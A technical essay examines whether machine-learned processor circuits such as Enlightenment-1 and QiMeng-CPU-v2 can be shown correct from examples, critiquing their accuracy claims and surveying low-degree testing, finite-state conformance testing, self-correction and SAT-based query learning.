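The team's first theorem states that expanding a leaf never lowers the diagram's accuracy. A leaf's best constant is whichever value its function takes more often. After an expansion, each side gets its own best constant, which is at least as accurate there as the old one. In an example from the conference version, a diagram with one node is right on 75% of inputs on one side and 50% on the other, or 62.5% overall. Expanding the weaker side gives two leaves that are each right on 75% of their inputs, which raises the total to 75%.

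The proof assumes that the learner knows the best constant, but in practice the learner has to estimate it from samples. Suppose a function outputs 1 on 60% of inputs on both sides of a new node. With five samples per side, each side has a 32% chance of choosing 0 by mistake, and a mistake on one side lowers the accuracy from 60% to 50%. With a million samples, the problem nearly disappears, because a wrong choice is likely only when 0 and 1 are almost equally common, and then it barely lowers accuracy.

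A leaf whose sampled outputs are all the same is more concerning. The learner treats it as a constant and stops expanding it, although its function may take the other value on one input in a billion. The theorem guarantees that another expansion would do no harm, but it does not show whether one is needed.

Accuracy can also stay flat for a long time. Parity, which defeated the decision trees in the 2020 contest, is the extreme case. Accuracy stays at 50% until the learner expands the last bit, then jumps to 100%. Something similar happens in the adder:

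| Input bits expanded so far | Accuracy on c8 | Accuracy on c7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| a7 | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| a7 and b7 | 75.2% | 50.4% |

The second expansion adds almost nothing to accuracy, but it lets the learner merge eight leaves into four. Parity works the same way. With merging, its diagram needs only two nodes per level after the first, so the learner can reach the last level without building a large diagram.

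The team often describes the method as reaching full accuracy. The project's web page, *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* (State Key Lab of Processors), mentions "gradually achieving 100% design accuracy", and *QiMeng* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes repeated repairs that converge to 100%. The theorem guarantees 100% only once every path has tested every input bit that matters to it. In the worst case, the diagram is by then a complete truth table, and any method that fills in the whole table is also 100% accurate. The theorem does not estimate how many expansions a 1,798-bit processor needs to reach a given accuracy. It also covers only expansion, not merging, which can introduce errors.

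### Merging and the million-sample limit

The second theorem deals with errors from merging. Let K be the number of samples in each comparison and T the number of merges. The theorem puts the probability that the finished diagram has an error rate above ε at no more than

T/(Kε).

The proof first bounds the error from a single merge. If two leaves disagree on a fraction r of inputs, they match on all K random samples with probability (1−r)^K. If they match, the learner merges them and introduces an error of r; otherwise it introduces none. The average error is therefore r(1−r)^K, which is below 1/K for every r. Since the error is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that it exceeds ε with probability at most 1/(Kε).

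Both versions cap K at one million samples per node. For ε = 10^-13, Kε is then 10^-7, so the theorem's bound on the probability of a single bad merge is ten million, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Reducing the bound to 5% for one merge would take 2 × 10^14 samples.

A processor also needs many merges. Neither version reports T, but we can estimate it roughly from the shape of the diagram. A diagram with M nodes has 2M outgoing branches. About half lead to a node that the learner created for that branch, and the rest lead to a constant or an existing node, which the learner chose using samples. According to the preprint, the diagram has about a million nodes, which suggests about a million such choices. With T at one million, reaching 5% would take 2 × 10^20 samples per comparison.

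Markov's inequality is crude, so (1−r)^K gives a better idea of what a million samples can detect:

| Share of inputs on which two leaves disagree | Chance that a million samples miss the difference |
|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 0.005% |
| 10^-6 | 37% |
| 10^-7 | 90% |
| 10^-9 | 99.9% |
| 10^-13 | 99.99999% |

If two leaves match on a million samples, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most three inputs in a million. If the 5% chance of error has to cover a million comparisons, the limit rises to about 17 in a million. Both limits are far above 10^-13.

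The last step of the proof is also wrong. It assumes that if every merge has an error rate below ε, so does the whole diagram, but errors can add up. A thousand merges that are each wrong on a different 10^-13 of the inputs give a total error rate of 10^-10.

The theorem's formula can still be justified another way. Averages add up even when the merges depend on each other, so if each merge adds less than 1/K on average, T merges add less than T/K. Applying Markov's inequality to this total gives T/(Kε) again.

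However, this argument works only if T counts every comparison the learner makes, including those that find a difference. Suppose a new leaf differs from each of 10,000 existing nodes on one input in 100,000. One comparison misses the difference 0.005% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 10,000 misses it is about 36%. The team allows diagrams up to 10,000 nodes wide, so a search could require this many comparisons. The same problem arises when testing many candidate circuits and keeping one that passes.

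### What the examples could support

The zero-failure bound does not apply to the processor's 2^40 examples because they were training data. If the processor had instead passed 2^40 fresh random tests, those tests alone would put its error rate below 2.7 × 10^-12 with 95% confidence. Certifying 10^-13 takes 3 × 10^13 tests without a failure, about 27 times as many.

The validation programs contained more than a billion instructions. Even if all of them were fresh and independent, a billion tests without an error would support only an error rate of 3 × 10^-9, which is 30,000 times the claimed rate. The evidence is probably weaker than that, since programs repeat instructions in loops. The design process also feeds failed tests back to the learner, so some of the validation programs may have shaped the circuit.

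An Occam bound can use the training examples, but it weakens as the circuit grows. By the earlier formula for counting circuits, describing 4,272,680 gates with 1,798 inputs takes about 205 million bits. Multiplying this by ln 2 and dividing by 2^40 examples gives an error rate of at most 1.3 × 10^-4. Treating circuits that differ only in how their gates are numbered as the same circuit lowers the bound to about 7 × 10^-5. To reach 10^-13 this way, the learner would need about 10^21 independently drawn examples and a circuit that fits all of them.

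The next table converts these figures into the average time between errors for a chip that handles a new input in each cycle at 300 MHz:

| Basis for the figure | Error rate | Average time between errors |
|---|---|---|
| The claimed accuracy | 10^-13 | 9.3 hours |
| 2^40 fresh tests without a failure | 2.7 × 10^-12 | 20 minutes |
| A billion fresh tests without a failure | 3.0 × 10^-9 | 1.1 seconds |
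| Occam bound for 2^40 training examples | 1.3 × 10^-4 | 26 microseconds |

All but the first row are upper limits on the error rate, and the chip's error rate must be far below the last two for it to run Linux. But even an error rate of exactly 10^-13 would mean a wrong result about every nine hours, which is poor for a processor. In practice the chip handles fewer new inputs than that figure assumes. Its Dhrystone score implies about 18,500 cycles per pass through a short loop, so it probably spends most of its time waiting for memory.

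### A branch that random inputs almost never take

RISC-V's "branch if equal" instruction can hide the same kind of fault as the equality comparator in the previous section. It makes the program jump if two registers hold the same number. Ten bits of the instruction identify it, so a random instruction is of this type with probability 2^-10. Two different 32-bit registers filled at random hold the same number with probability 2^-32.

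Suppose a processor never makes this jump unless the instruction specifies the same register twice. It would be wrong on only about 2.2 × 10^-13 of uniformly random inputs, so its accuracy would have twelve nines. Yet almost any ordinary program would run incorrectly on it, because programs constantly compare registers to decide when to leave a loop or which case to handle.

Even 2^40 uniform training examples would probably not correct this fault, because there is about a 78% chance that none of them contains a jump of this kind. Sampling at individual nodes is only a limited help. Even after the diagram has identified the instruction and the two registers, a million random samples have only a 0.02% chance of including a pair of equal values, so the leaf would almost always look like a constant 0.

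Enlightenment-1 runs Linux, so it must have learned to compare registers correctly. It probably learned this from the other part of its training data, which came from existing test programs and contains equal values far more often than random inputs do. Those programs improved the processor, but a bound that assumes uniformly random examples does not match how the team trained it.

### Where the thirteen nines came from

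The team took its accuracy target from Intel's Pentium 4. In both versions of the paper, it states that Intel ran a billion tests of 10,000 instructions each while validating that processor, and concludes that the processor's accuracy had to be above 99.99999999999%. The team seems to have reasoned that the tests covered 10^13 instructions, so the error rate should be below one in 10^13. But even if all 10^13 instructions had run without an error, that would only show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 3 × 10^-13. The number of tests Intel ran also doesn't establish how accurate the processor had to be.

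The cited source, Bentley's *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor*, gives neither the billion tests nor the accuracy. It reports 2.384 × 10^11 simulated clock cycles before Intel sent the design to the factory, about a fortieth of 10^13. A 1 GHz processor would run that many cycles in four minutes, but Intel's simulator managed only a few cycles per second on each machine, so the work took several thousand computers. The testing was also not error-free, as simulation found 5,809 bugs. The figure of a billion may come from elsewhere, such as AnandTech's *Intel’s System Validation Labs*, which reports that Intel performed about a billion tests on every processor and chipset it validated.

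Later papers vary the number of nines. Zhang and colleagues also attribute an accuracy figure to the Pentium 4, but with fewer nines.

Bentley reports that Intel supplemented random testing with more than 10,000 formal proofs about parts of the design, mainly floating-point arithmetic and instruction decoding. The proofs exposed over 100 bugs, and Bentley believed that other checks before manufacture would have missed about 20 of them. One bug affected multiplication and would appear on about one in 5 × 10^20 random pairs of numbers, some 50 million times less often than an error rate of 10^-13 allows. Bentley still thought it could have led to a recall like the one for the Pentium division bug. Thirteen nines on random inputs would therefore not have been enough by the practice of Intel, the company that supposedly set the standard.

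### Evidence that the bounds leave out

These bounds do not show that Enlightenment-1 has many errors. They treat the processor as an arbitrary circuit that fits random data, so they leave out several reasons to trust it.

Engineers wrote the existing test programs to exercise particular functions, so each can be far more useful than a random input. But a large collection of programs can still leave big gaps. Intel's team wrote a new suite of more than 12,000 tests for the Pentium 4 and found that it covered less than 10% of the paths through the processor's microcode, the built-in routines that carry out complex instructions. The team had set up memory in the tests to avoid slow special cases such as page faults. When Intel changed the tests to include those cases, it found several more bugs. It then ran an older suite inherited from earlier processors and found nothing important.

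The diagram's structure also helps when a test fails, because the learner can follow the input to the leaf that gave the wrong output and expand the diagram there. A neural network has no equivalent place to make a repair. Cheng and colleagues add that people can inspect any part of a BSD and check it with a SAT solver.

Sampling at individual nodes can also find errors that whole-circuit tests would miss. Suppose only one random input in a billion reaches a certain node. About a thousand of a trillion random whole-circuit tests would reach it, but the learner can take a million samples at the node itself. If these limit the disagreement between two leaves there to three inputs in a million, wrongly merging them adds at most 3 × 10^-15 to the total error rate. The method is much less precise near the top of the diagram, where a disagreement on one input in 100 million would affect the whole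 circuit and a million samples would miss it 99% of the time.

To sample a node in this way, the learner must choose some of the input bits, so it needs an oracle that can answer new queries. The preprint suggests using a software simulator or an existing processor with the same instruction set. A simulator's code can be read, which weakens the case for treating the target as a black box. If a formal model of the instruction set exists, comparing the circuit with it could settle questions that sampling leaves open.

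Finally, the chip boots an operating system and runs long benchmark programs. Both require many correct steps in a row, and wrong results in common instructions would soon cause visible problems. This is good evidence that the chip works in ordinary use, but weaker evidence about rare instructions, unusual combinations of register values, and errors that change a result without crashing the program.

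### QiMeng-CPU-v2 and 100% precision

Enlightenment-1 executes one instruction at a time. Its successor, QiMeng-CPU-v2, is a superscalar processor, which can execute several at once. The main difficulty is that an instruction often needs the result of the one before it. Cheng and colleagues (2025) added a learned predictor that supplies that result early so that both instructions can run together.

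The predictor has two parts. One stores a small set of processor states that are likely to be useful again. The team chose them with simulated annealing, a search method that makes small random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. The other is a circuit learned as a BSD. It outputs a predicted value and a signal that indicates whether the processor should use that value.

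This signal makes the accuracy problem easier. If the predictor makes no prediction, the processor waits and loses a little time, but a wrong prediction may lead it to compute a wrong result. The team therefore required 100% precision, meaning that every value the predictor supplies must be right, but let it skip as many predictions as necessary. Overall, it supplied about 70% of the values that instructions were waiting for, compared with 75% for a predictor designed by engineers.

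Cheng and colleagues justify the precision by citing the earlier proof that a BSD becomes more accurate as it grows, but accuracy and precision are different measures. Suppose 80 of 100 values are predictable. A predictor that supplies ten of them correctly and declines the other 90 values is right in 30 cases, because declining the 20 unpredictable values is also correct. Its accuracy is 30% and its precision is 100%. After more training, it might supply 75 correct values, decline 19 of the 20 unpredictable ones, and supply one wrong value, which gives the processor a fault. Its accuracy rises to 94%, but its precision falls to 98.7%.

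Formal checking could provide a real guarantee. After training, an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver to formulas about numbers and other data, can check the predictor. If it finds a wrong prediction, the learner trains on more examples until the predictor passes. The results list 100% precision for every version tested, but do not separate what the solver proved from what the tests showed. The solver also needs a readable description of the right answers. The single-cycle processor that the design starts from could serve as one, but the proof would then show only that the predictor agrees with that processor, including any mistakes in it.

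In tests of the whole processor, QiMeng-CPU-v2 correctly ran more than 10^12 instructions from Linux, the SPEC benchmarks and other programs, about a thousand times the validation reported for Enlightenment-1. If the instructions were independent draws from the operating distribution, this result would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3 × 10^-12. That bound is still 30 times the error rate claimed earlier. QiMeng-CPU-v2 has about 17 million gates, and in simulation its Dhrystone score was about 380 times that of Enlightenment-1, close to that of ARM's Cortex-A53 from the 2010s. The team was preparing a 28-nanometre chip.

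Zhang and colleagues plan to combine this work with language models. A model would write a hardware description from a specification in ordinary language, and software would convert the description into a BSD. The system would then check the BSD against a sample of correct input-output pairs and expand the nodes that gave wrong outputs. Because it would start from a specification, the system would no longer depend on examples alone. But if it checks the result only on sampled pairs, the same limits apply to its accuracy.

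## Function classes in which finite tests settle every input

Random tests could not show that the learned processor is right on every input, because a wrong circuit may differ from its target on just one input. In some classes of functions, however, any two different members disagree on a sizeable share of inputs, so an error rate below that share must be zero. If the target and the learned circuit both belong to such a class, a modest number of random tests can show that they agree on every input.

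### How polynomials rule out rare errors

Every Boolean function has exactly one expression as an XOR of products of its input bits, possibly with a constant 1. This expression is a polynomial over the two-element field, where addition is XOR (written ⊕) and multiplication is AND. Its degree is the number of bits in its longest product.

Three-bit majority is ab ⊕ ac ⊕ bc, which has degree 2. The faulty circuit from the first section, c AND (a OR b), is ac ⊕ bc ⊕ abc, which has degree 3. Their XOR, ab ⊕ abc, equals 1 exactly where they disagree, which is on one of the eight inputs, 110.

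Functions of degree 3 cannot disagree more rarely than that. In general, two different polynomials of degree at most d disagree on at least a fraction 2^-d of inputs. Bhattacharyya, Kopparty and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Testing of Reed-Muller Codes*, use this fact as the minimum distance of a family of error-correcting codes. The proof is short:

1. Let p be the XOR of the two polynomials. It is not zero, and its degree is at most d.
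2. Pick one of the longest products in p, with k bits, and fix all the other input bits in any way.
3. This leaves a polynomial in the k bits. It still contains their full product, because only a longer product could have turned into the same one and cancelled it.
4. A polynomial with a product left in it is not the constant 0, so it equals 1 on at least one of the 2^k settings of the k bits.

This holds for every setting of the other bits, so p equals 1 on at least a 2^-k fraction of inputs, where k is at most d.

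A wrong circuit in the class therefore has an error rate of at least 2^-d on uniformly random inputs. By the zero-failure formula, a clean run rules out any error at all, with confidence 1−δ, if

N ≥ 2^d · ln(1/δ).

For d = 20 and δ = 10^-6, that is 1,048,576 × 13.8, or about 14.5 million tests. If the circuit passes them all, its error rate is zero with confidence 1 − δ, whereas without the degree limit the same result would only put the error rate below about one in a million. The number of tests needed does not depend on the number of input bits. The tests must be uniformly random, but the conclusion holds for every operating distribution, including one that an attacker chooses.

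### Few relevant bits, shallow trees and long carries

A function that depends on only k input bits has degree at most k, since its products contain only those bits. Two different functions that each depend on ten bits may together depend on 20, but their XOR still has degree at most ten, so they differ on at least 1 in 1,024 inputs. For δ = 10^-6, 14,147 tests without a mismatch are enough.

A decision tree of depth d also has degree at most d. Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, writes a tree with bit x at its root as x·f₁ ⊕ (1⊕x)·f₀, where f₁ and f₀ are its two branches, so each level adds at most one to the degree. A tree of depth ten can depend on 1,023 different bits, yet it needs no more tests than a function of ten bits. One team in the 2020 contest submitted trees of depth at most eight. If a target had also been such a tree,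 a wrong entry would have passed all 6,400 held-out examples with probability about one in 75 billion.

Training examples can also establish that the learned function is exactly the target, but the number needed then comes from the union bound in the PAC section. For functions that depend on ten of 64 input bits, the bound gives about 767,000 random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, again with δ = 10^-6, any function in the class that fits all of them is exactly the target.

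The method becomes expensive as the degree grows, because each extra degree doubles the number of tests:

| Function | Degree | Random tests for δ = 10^-6 | Time at a million tests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of any input bits | 1 | 28 | Under a millisecond |
| Carry out of an 8-bit adder | 9 | 7,074 | 7 milliseconds |
| Any function of 20 relevant bits | At most 20 | 14.5 million | 15 seconds |
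| Carry out of a 32-bit adder | 33 | 1.2 × 10^11 | 33 hours |
| Equality of two 64-bit words | 64 | 2.5 × 10^20 | 8 million years |

The adder's degrees come from the rule for carries. If cᵢ is the carry into position i, the next carry is aᵢbᵢ ⊕ cᵢ(aᵢ ⊕ bᵢ). Each position multiplies the old carry by one more bit, so the degree rises from 2 for the first carry to 33 for the thirty-second. *Polynomial Expressions of Carries in p-ary Arithmetics* (Kaji, Maeno and colleagues, 2015) derives such polynomials for other number bases. The 33-hour test is still far faster than trying all 2^64 pairs of 32-bit numbers, which would take 585,000 years, but testing a 64-bit adder this way would take 16 million years.

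Point functions are the worst case because they always have the full degree n (*Perfect Combinatorial Structures in Coding Theory and Cryptography*, 2026). Limiting the number of gates does not exclude them, since 63 two-input AND gates are enough to build one on 64 bits.

### Chosen inputs instead of random ones

Some classes also have fixed lists of tests that identify the function with no failure probability δ. An affine function is an XOR of some of its n input bits, possibly flipped. Its outputs on n+1 inputs determine its outputs on all 2^n. The all-zero input shows whether the result is flipped, and each input with a single 1 then shows whether that bit is included in the XOR.

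If a Boolean function is a polynomial of degree at most d, testing every input with at most d ones determines it completely. *Probabilistic estimation of the algebraic degree of Boolean functions* (Sălăgean and Reyes-Paredes, 2023) gives the formula for recovering the polynomial from the outputs. A product of input variables appears in the polynomial exactly when the outputs on all inputs whose ones lie within that product XOR to 1. With 64 input bits and degree 2, this takes 2,081 tests.

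With 64 bits and degree 20, a fixed list needs about 3 × 10^16 tests. No shorter fixed list works, because fewer outputs than possible products cannot determine all the coefficients. Random testing needed only 14.5 million tests, because a random sample only has to expose the one wrong polynomial being tested, which was settled before the sample was drawn, while a fixed list has to expose every possible wrong polynomial.

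A list made for one particular function can be much shorter. Bshouty calls a set of inputs a teaching set for a function if no other member of the class gives the same outputs on all of them. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) gives the example of an AND of k bits, some of them negated. Two inputs make the AND output 1, one with all the remaining bits set to 0 and one with them all set to 1, which shows that the remaining bits do not matter. Then k more inputs each violate one of the k conditions, which shows that each condition is needed. For an AND of 20 bits out of 64, these 22 inputs replace 14.5 million random ones.

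But the reduction in tests depends on which circuit the learner proposes. If that circuit always outputs 0 and the target might be any AND of 20 bits, the tester must search as it would for a point function, which takes at least 2^20 inputs.

For functions that depend on only a few input bits, *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (2017) describes universal sets, which are lists of inputs in which every choice of d positions shows all 2^d patterns. Two different functions of five relevant bits depend on at most ten bits between them, so a universal set for d = 10 always contains an input on which they differ. With 64 input bits, 48,000 random inputs will almost certainly form such a set. Once someone has verified that the list is universal, testers can use it for every function in the class with no chance of failure.

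### Machines whose stored bits are out of reach

Everything so far assumes that the tester can set the stored bits as well as the inputs. If the stored bits can't be set, the tester has to feed in sequences of inputs, and the target is a finite-state machine, which moves between a limited number of internal states as it reads each input.

No finite set of test sequences can rule out every faulty machine. If the longest test has N inputs, a machine can behave correctly for N inputs and go wrong on the next, as Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. A finite set can be enough if the number of states is limited. Chow and Vasilevskii independently showed how to construct such a set with what is now called the W-method.

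Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, illustrate the method with a four-state machine that reads words made of the letters a and b and accepts those whose second-to-last letter is a. Suppose a learner has inferred this machine and wants to compare it with a black box. The tester builds the suite from the learned machine:

1. Find words that reach every state. Here, the empty word, a, aa and ab do so.
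2. Find words that tell every two states apart. The empty word separates accepting states from rejecting ones, and the word a separates the rest.
3. Join each word from step 1 to each word from step 2, with every possible sequence of up to k+1 letters in between.

If the black box has at most k more states than the learned machine and matches it on every test, the two agree on all of the infinitely many words. Across the tests, the first part and up to k of the middle letters reach every state the black box can have. One more letter tries each move out of each state, and the last part checks where the move led. The tester must be able to return the black box to its starting state before each test.

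With k = 0, the example needs only 14 different words, none longer than four letters. But one more stored bit can double the number of states, and the suite grows exponentially with the number of extra states:

| Stored bits the black box may have | States | Extra states (k) | Test words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 239 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 61,439 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 | 4 billion |
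| 6 | 64 | 60 | 1.7 × 10^19 |

*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives a general bound on the number of tests, which is at most proportional to n²·p^(k+1) for n states and p input letters. For a circuit with 32 input pins, a letter is any of 2^32 bit patterns, so even k = 0 means billions of tests. The method suits small controllers and communication protocols much better than processors.

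In recent work, Vaandrager and Melse replaced the limit on the number of states with a limit on distance. They assume that every state of the black box lies within k inputs of a state that the words from step 1 reach. They proved that the test suites of the W-method and two related, more economical methods are also complete under this assumption, but that three other well-known methods can miss faults. Their example is a model of a FreeBSD server's network software with 55 states and 13 inputs. Under the limit on states, a suite with k = 2 covers black boxes with up to 57 states. Under the limit on distance, the same suite also covers machines with as many as 9,309 states, provided the extra states are at most two inputs away from those the words reach, so it would still miss a fault behind a secret sequence of ten inputs.

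Kocsis and colleagues extended the W-method to machines that may take several paths at once and to machines that add up numerical weights. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) gives smaller suites that are complete under further assumptions about the black box. Some limit on structure is necessary, and a limit on running time is not enough. In *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, Papazov and Flammarion (2025) proved that functions computable in linear time cannot be identified from polynomial-size sets of examples, whereas finite-state machines can.

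### Testing the premise

The guarantee depends on the target's degree, so a tester needs a way to check the degree by experiment. The classic example is the linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld. A function f is linear if it is an XOR of some of its input bits, or equivalently if f(x) ⊕ f(y) = f(x⊕y) for all x and y, where x⊕y is the bitwise XOR. The test picks x and y at random and checks this equation.

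If a function f passes the linearity test with probability 1−ε, some linear function agrees with it on at least a fraction 1−ε of inputs. O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives a compact proof. For each linear function, take the share of inputs on which f agrees with it minus the share on which f disagrees. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, so the sum of their cubes is at most the largest of the numbers. The probability of passing is one half plus half the sum of the cubes, so the largest number is at least 1−2ε, and the corresponding linear function disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

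Suppose a circuit passes three million runs of the linearity test, each checking that f(x) ⊕ f(y) = f(x⊕y) for random x and y. This gives 95% confidence that f differs from some linear function on at most one input in a million, but it does not show that f is linear. A circuit that XORs 64 bits but flips its answer on one secret input fails the test only when x, y or x⊕y is that input, which happens about three times in 2^64 runs.

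Tests for higher degrees can also pass functions they should reject. To check whether a function's degree is below k, Sălăgean and Reyes-Paredes pick a random starting input and k random patterns of bits to flip, then XOR the outputs for all 2^k combinations of flips. The result is always 0 if the degree is below k. If the degree is exactly k, each run gives 1 with probability between 0.289 and 0.5, so nine runs reduce the chance of a wrong pass to below 5%. They left functions of degree above k to future work. Some of these are much harder to detect, such as a point function, which outputs 1 on only one input. On 64 bits, a test for degree at most 20 catches a point function in at most about one run in 9 trillion.

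Bhattacharyya and colleagues showed that such a test can detect functions that differ from every polynomial of degree d on at least a fraction ε of inputs using on the order of 2^d + 1/ε queries, and that no test can do better by more than a constant factor. Experiments can therefore support the claim that a target is close to a low-degree polynomial, but the claim that it equals one needs other evidence. If the target is close but not equal, passing enough tests certifies only that a learned low-degree circuit equals the nearby polynomial, so the circuit still errs on the fraction of inputs where the target differs from that polynomial.

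### Correcting a mostly right circuit

A known structure can also repair errors that nobody has located. Suppose the target f is linear and the learned circuit g is right on 99% of uniformly random inputs. To find f(x), pick a random r and compute

g(x⊕r) ⊕ g(r).

If both of g's outputs are right, g(x⊕r) ⊕ g(r) equals f(x⊕r) ⊕ f(r), which is f(x) because f is linear. Taken separately, x⊕r and r are each uniformly random, so if g is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, each output is wrong with probability at most 1%. The result is therefore right with probability at least 98% for every x, including inputs on which g itself is always wrong. Repeating this 11 times with fresh r and taking the majority reduces the error probability to below 3 in 100 million. These bounds hold even if an attacker chooses x, as long as the attacker doesn't know r in advance.

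*Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes how self-testing and self-correction work together. The test rejects circuits that are often wrong, and self-correction fixes the rare errors that the test cannot detect.

An adder's carries have high degree as polynomials over the two-element field, but addition has a different useful structure in ordinary arithmetic: x + y = (x + u) + (y − u) for any u. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) use this identity to correct a program that adds and subtracts but is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. For a random u, computing the right-hand side takes three calls to the program and gives the right sum more than half the time. A majority vote over many random values of u then gives the right sum with high probability.

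The errors have to be scattered, though. The last of the three additions always has the same total, x + y, so an adder that fails whenever the total is zero would still fail on those inputs. Multiplication modulo 2^32 avoids this problem. With random r and s, xy equals (x−r)(y−s) + (x−r)s + r(y−s) + rs, and the two factors in each product are uniformly random. If a multiplier is wrong on 1% of pairs, whichever pairs those are, this formula therefore gives the right answer for each pair with probability at least 96% before any voting, provided the additions and subtractions are correct.

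Other functions differ widely in how much error they tolerate:

- **Polynomials of degree d:** Alon and Weinstein (2012), in *Local Correction with Constant Error Rate*, report that correction takes on the order of 2^d queries and works if the error rate is below 2^-(d+3). For d = 20, that means fewer than about one error in 8 million inputs.
- **Functions of k relevant bits:** If the corrector knows the function but not which inputs play which part, Alon and Weinstein can correct almost all of them at an error rate of 0.1%, with a number of queries that grows only slightly faster than k.
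- **Weighted sums of bits:** When the output is an ordinary number instead of a bit, two queries are no longer enough. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (2024) gives a method whose number of queries grows roughly with the logarithm of n.
- **AND-like functions:** An AND of k bits is so close to the constant 0 that a circuit that always outputs 0 has an error rate of only 2^-k. Its answers contain no trace of which bits matter, so no number of queries to it can help.

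For the same reason, self-correction cannot repair the equality comparator that always answers "different".

Self-correction assumes that the target has the stated structure, but it assumes nothing about where a faulty circuit goes wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore use it to remove hidden backdoors from machine-learning models without finding them. If the target itself departs from the structure on one input, self-correction erases that exception too.

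### Who can supply a bound

The main objection is that a black box rarely comes with a proven limit on its degree or number of states. Vaandrager and Melse find the long interest in state limits "somewhat surprising" for this reason. The learned processor's team, for example, gave no limit on degree, and comparing two 32-bit registers has degree 32 even before counting the instruction bits that select the comparison.

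Designers sometimes know that a function belongs to a restricted class without knowing the function itself. A circuit that computes check bits for a standard error-correcting code is linear by definition, so n+1 tests per output are enough to identify the code. A chip's wiring may show that only six inputs reach a certain output, in which case testing all 64 combinations of those inputs determines that output, regardless of the logic in between.

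A symmetric function's output depends only on how many of its input bits are 1. Pavlov tried to learn the majority of 16 bits from queries and raised the accuracy from 72% to 86% by requiring the learned function to be symmetric. But a symmetric function of 16 bits has only 17 unknown outputs, one for each possible count, so a learner that assumes symmetry can query one input for each count and be right on all 65,536 inputs. Random tests would be less effective, because two symmetric functions may differ only on the all-zero input, which random tests are likely to miss.

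A limit on the function's degree has to hold for the device being tested, but a designer can usually vouch only for the design. If someone at the factory has added a Trojan that activates on a single 64-bit input, the degree rises to 64, and a tester who still assumes a limit of 20 will almost certainly certify the wrong function.

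## Using chosen inputs to eliminate every other candidate

Each fixed test list in the previous section depends on a theorem about one class of functions. A SAT solver can choose the tests for any finite class that we can write as a single circuit with adjustable settings. Let c(θ, x) be that circuit, where x is the input and θ is a string of k bits that can set the type of each gate, the source of each wire or the value of a secret key. Each θ gives one candidate, so there are at most 2^k candidates.

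The learner then runs this loop:

1. Ask the solver for an input x and two settings θ₁ and θ₂ that both reproduce every recorded example but give different outputs on x.
2. If the solver finds them, run the target on x, record the output and go back to step 1. The target cannot agree with both settings, so at least one of them drops out.
3. If the solver proves that no such x exists, return any setting that fits the examples.

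Ahmed and Shamsi (2026) describe this loop for recovering a circuit's hidden bits in *On Oracle-Guided Random Circuit Learning via Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability*. The loop must end because every round eliminates at least one setting. The solver's final proof covers all 2^n inputs and all pairs of remaining settings at once, because the formula is a miter of two copies of c that share x but have separate settings. If some setting matches the target exactly, it fits every example and is never eliminated. All the remaining settings then agree with it on every input, so the returned circuit is correct on every input. This guarantee does not involve an input distribution, ε or δ.

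### Three candidates and a target outside the class

Suppose the class contains only AND, OR and XOR. The table also shows NAND, the opposite of AND, which is not in the class:

| Input | AND | OR | XOR | NAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The solver might first return 01, where AND and OR differ. If the target outputs 0, only AND remains and the loop ends. If it outputs 1, OR and XOR remain, and they differ only on 11. The inputs 01 and 11 therefore identify any member of the class, and the learner never tries 00 or 10.

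Now suppose the target is NAND, which is not one of the three candidates. NAND outputs 1 on 01 and 0 on 11, just as XOR does, so the solver proves that no disagreement remains among the candidates that fit, and the learner returns XOR. But on 00, NAND outputs 1 and XOR outputs 0. The certificate correctly ruled out the other two candidates, but it did not show that the target was among the three. The solver never picked 00 because all three candidates give the same output there.

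When the target has a single output bit, this loop cannot reveal that the class is wrong. The solver's two settings fit all the earlier examples and give opposite outputs on the new input, so the target's answer matches one of them. At least one candidate therefore survives every round, and the loop ends with a certificate whatever the target is. With several output bits, the answer may match neither setting, and the learner may run out of candidates.

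In *Sciduction*, Seshia (2012) calls the choice of class a structure hypothesis and requires such a method to be sound only when that hypothesis is true. When it is false, the method may report that no candidate fits, or it may return a wrong candidate that fits every example seen so far. Running a few random tests afterwards can catch some of these errors. Eleven tests would expose the XOR answer with probability 96%, because it is wrong on a quarter of all inputs, but they would almost certainly miss the error if a 64-bit target differed from the returned circuit on only one input.

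The loop has worked well on small programs. *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) used it to recover readable versions of programs that someone had deliberately obscured, as malware writers do. The obscured program serves as the black box, and the candidates are all the loop-free combinations of instructions from a small library. One obscured program multiplied a number by 45 using nested conditions inside a loop. Seshia reports that the method reduced it to two shifts and two additions in less than half a second. The guarantee depends on the library containing the right instructions, and the researchers chose libraries by rules of thumb.

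### Membership queries and equivalence queries

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) gave the standard model for learning by asking questions. In a membership query, the learner chooses an input and receives the target's output on it. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole function and receives either "yes" or a counterexample, an input on which the proposal is wrong. The learner cannot choose which counterexample it gets, so its method must work with any of them.

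The solver loop uses only membership queries. Its final proof resembles a "yes" to an equivalence query, but it compares the candidates only with each other, not with the target. A real equivalence query would have caught the mistake with NAND by returning 00, the only input on which NAND and XOR differ.

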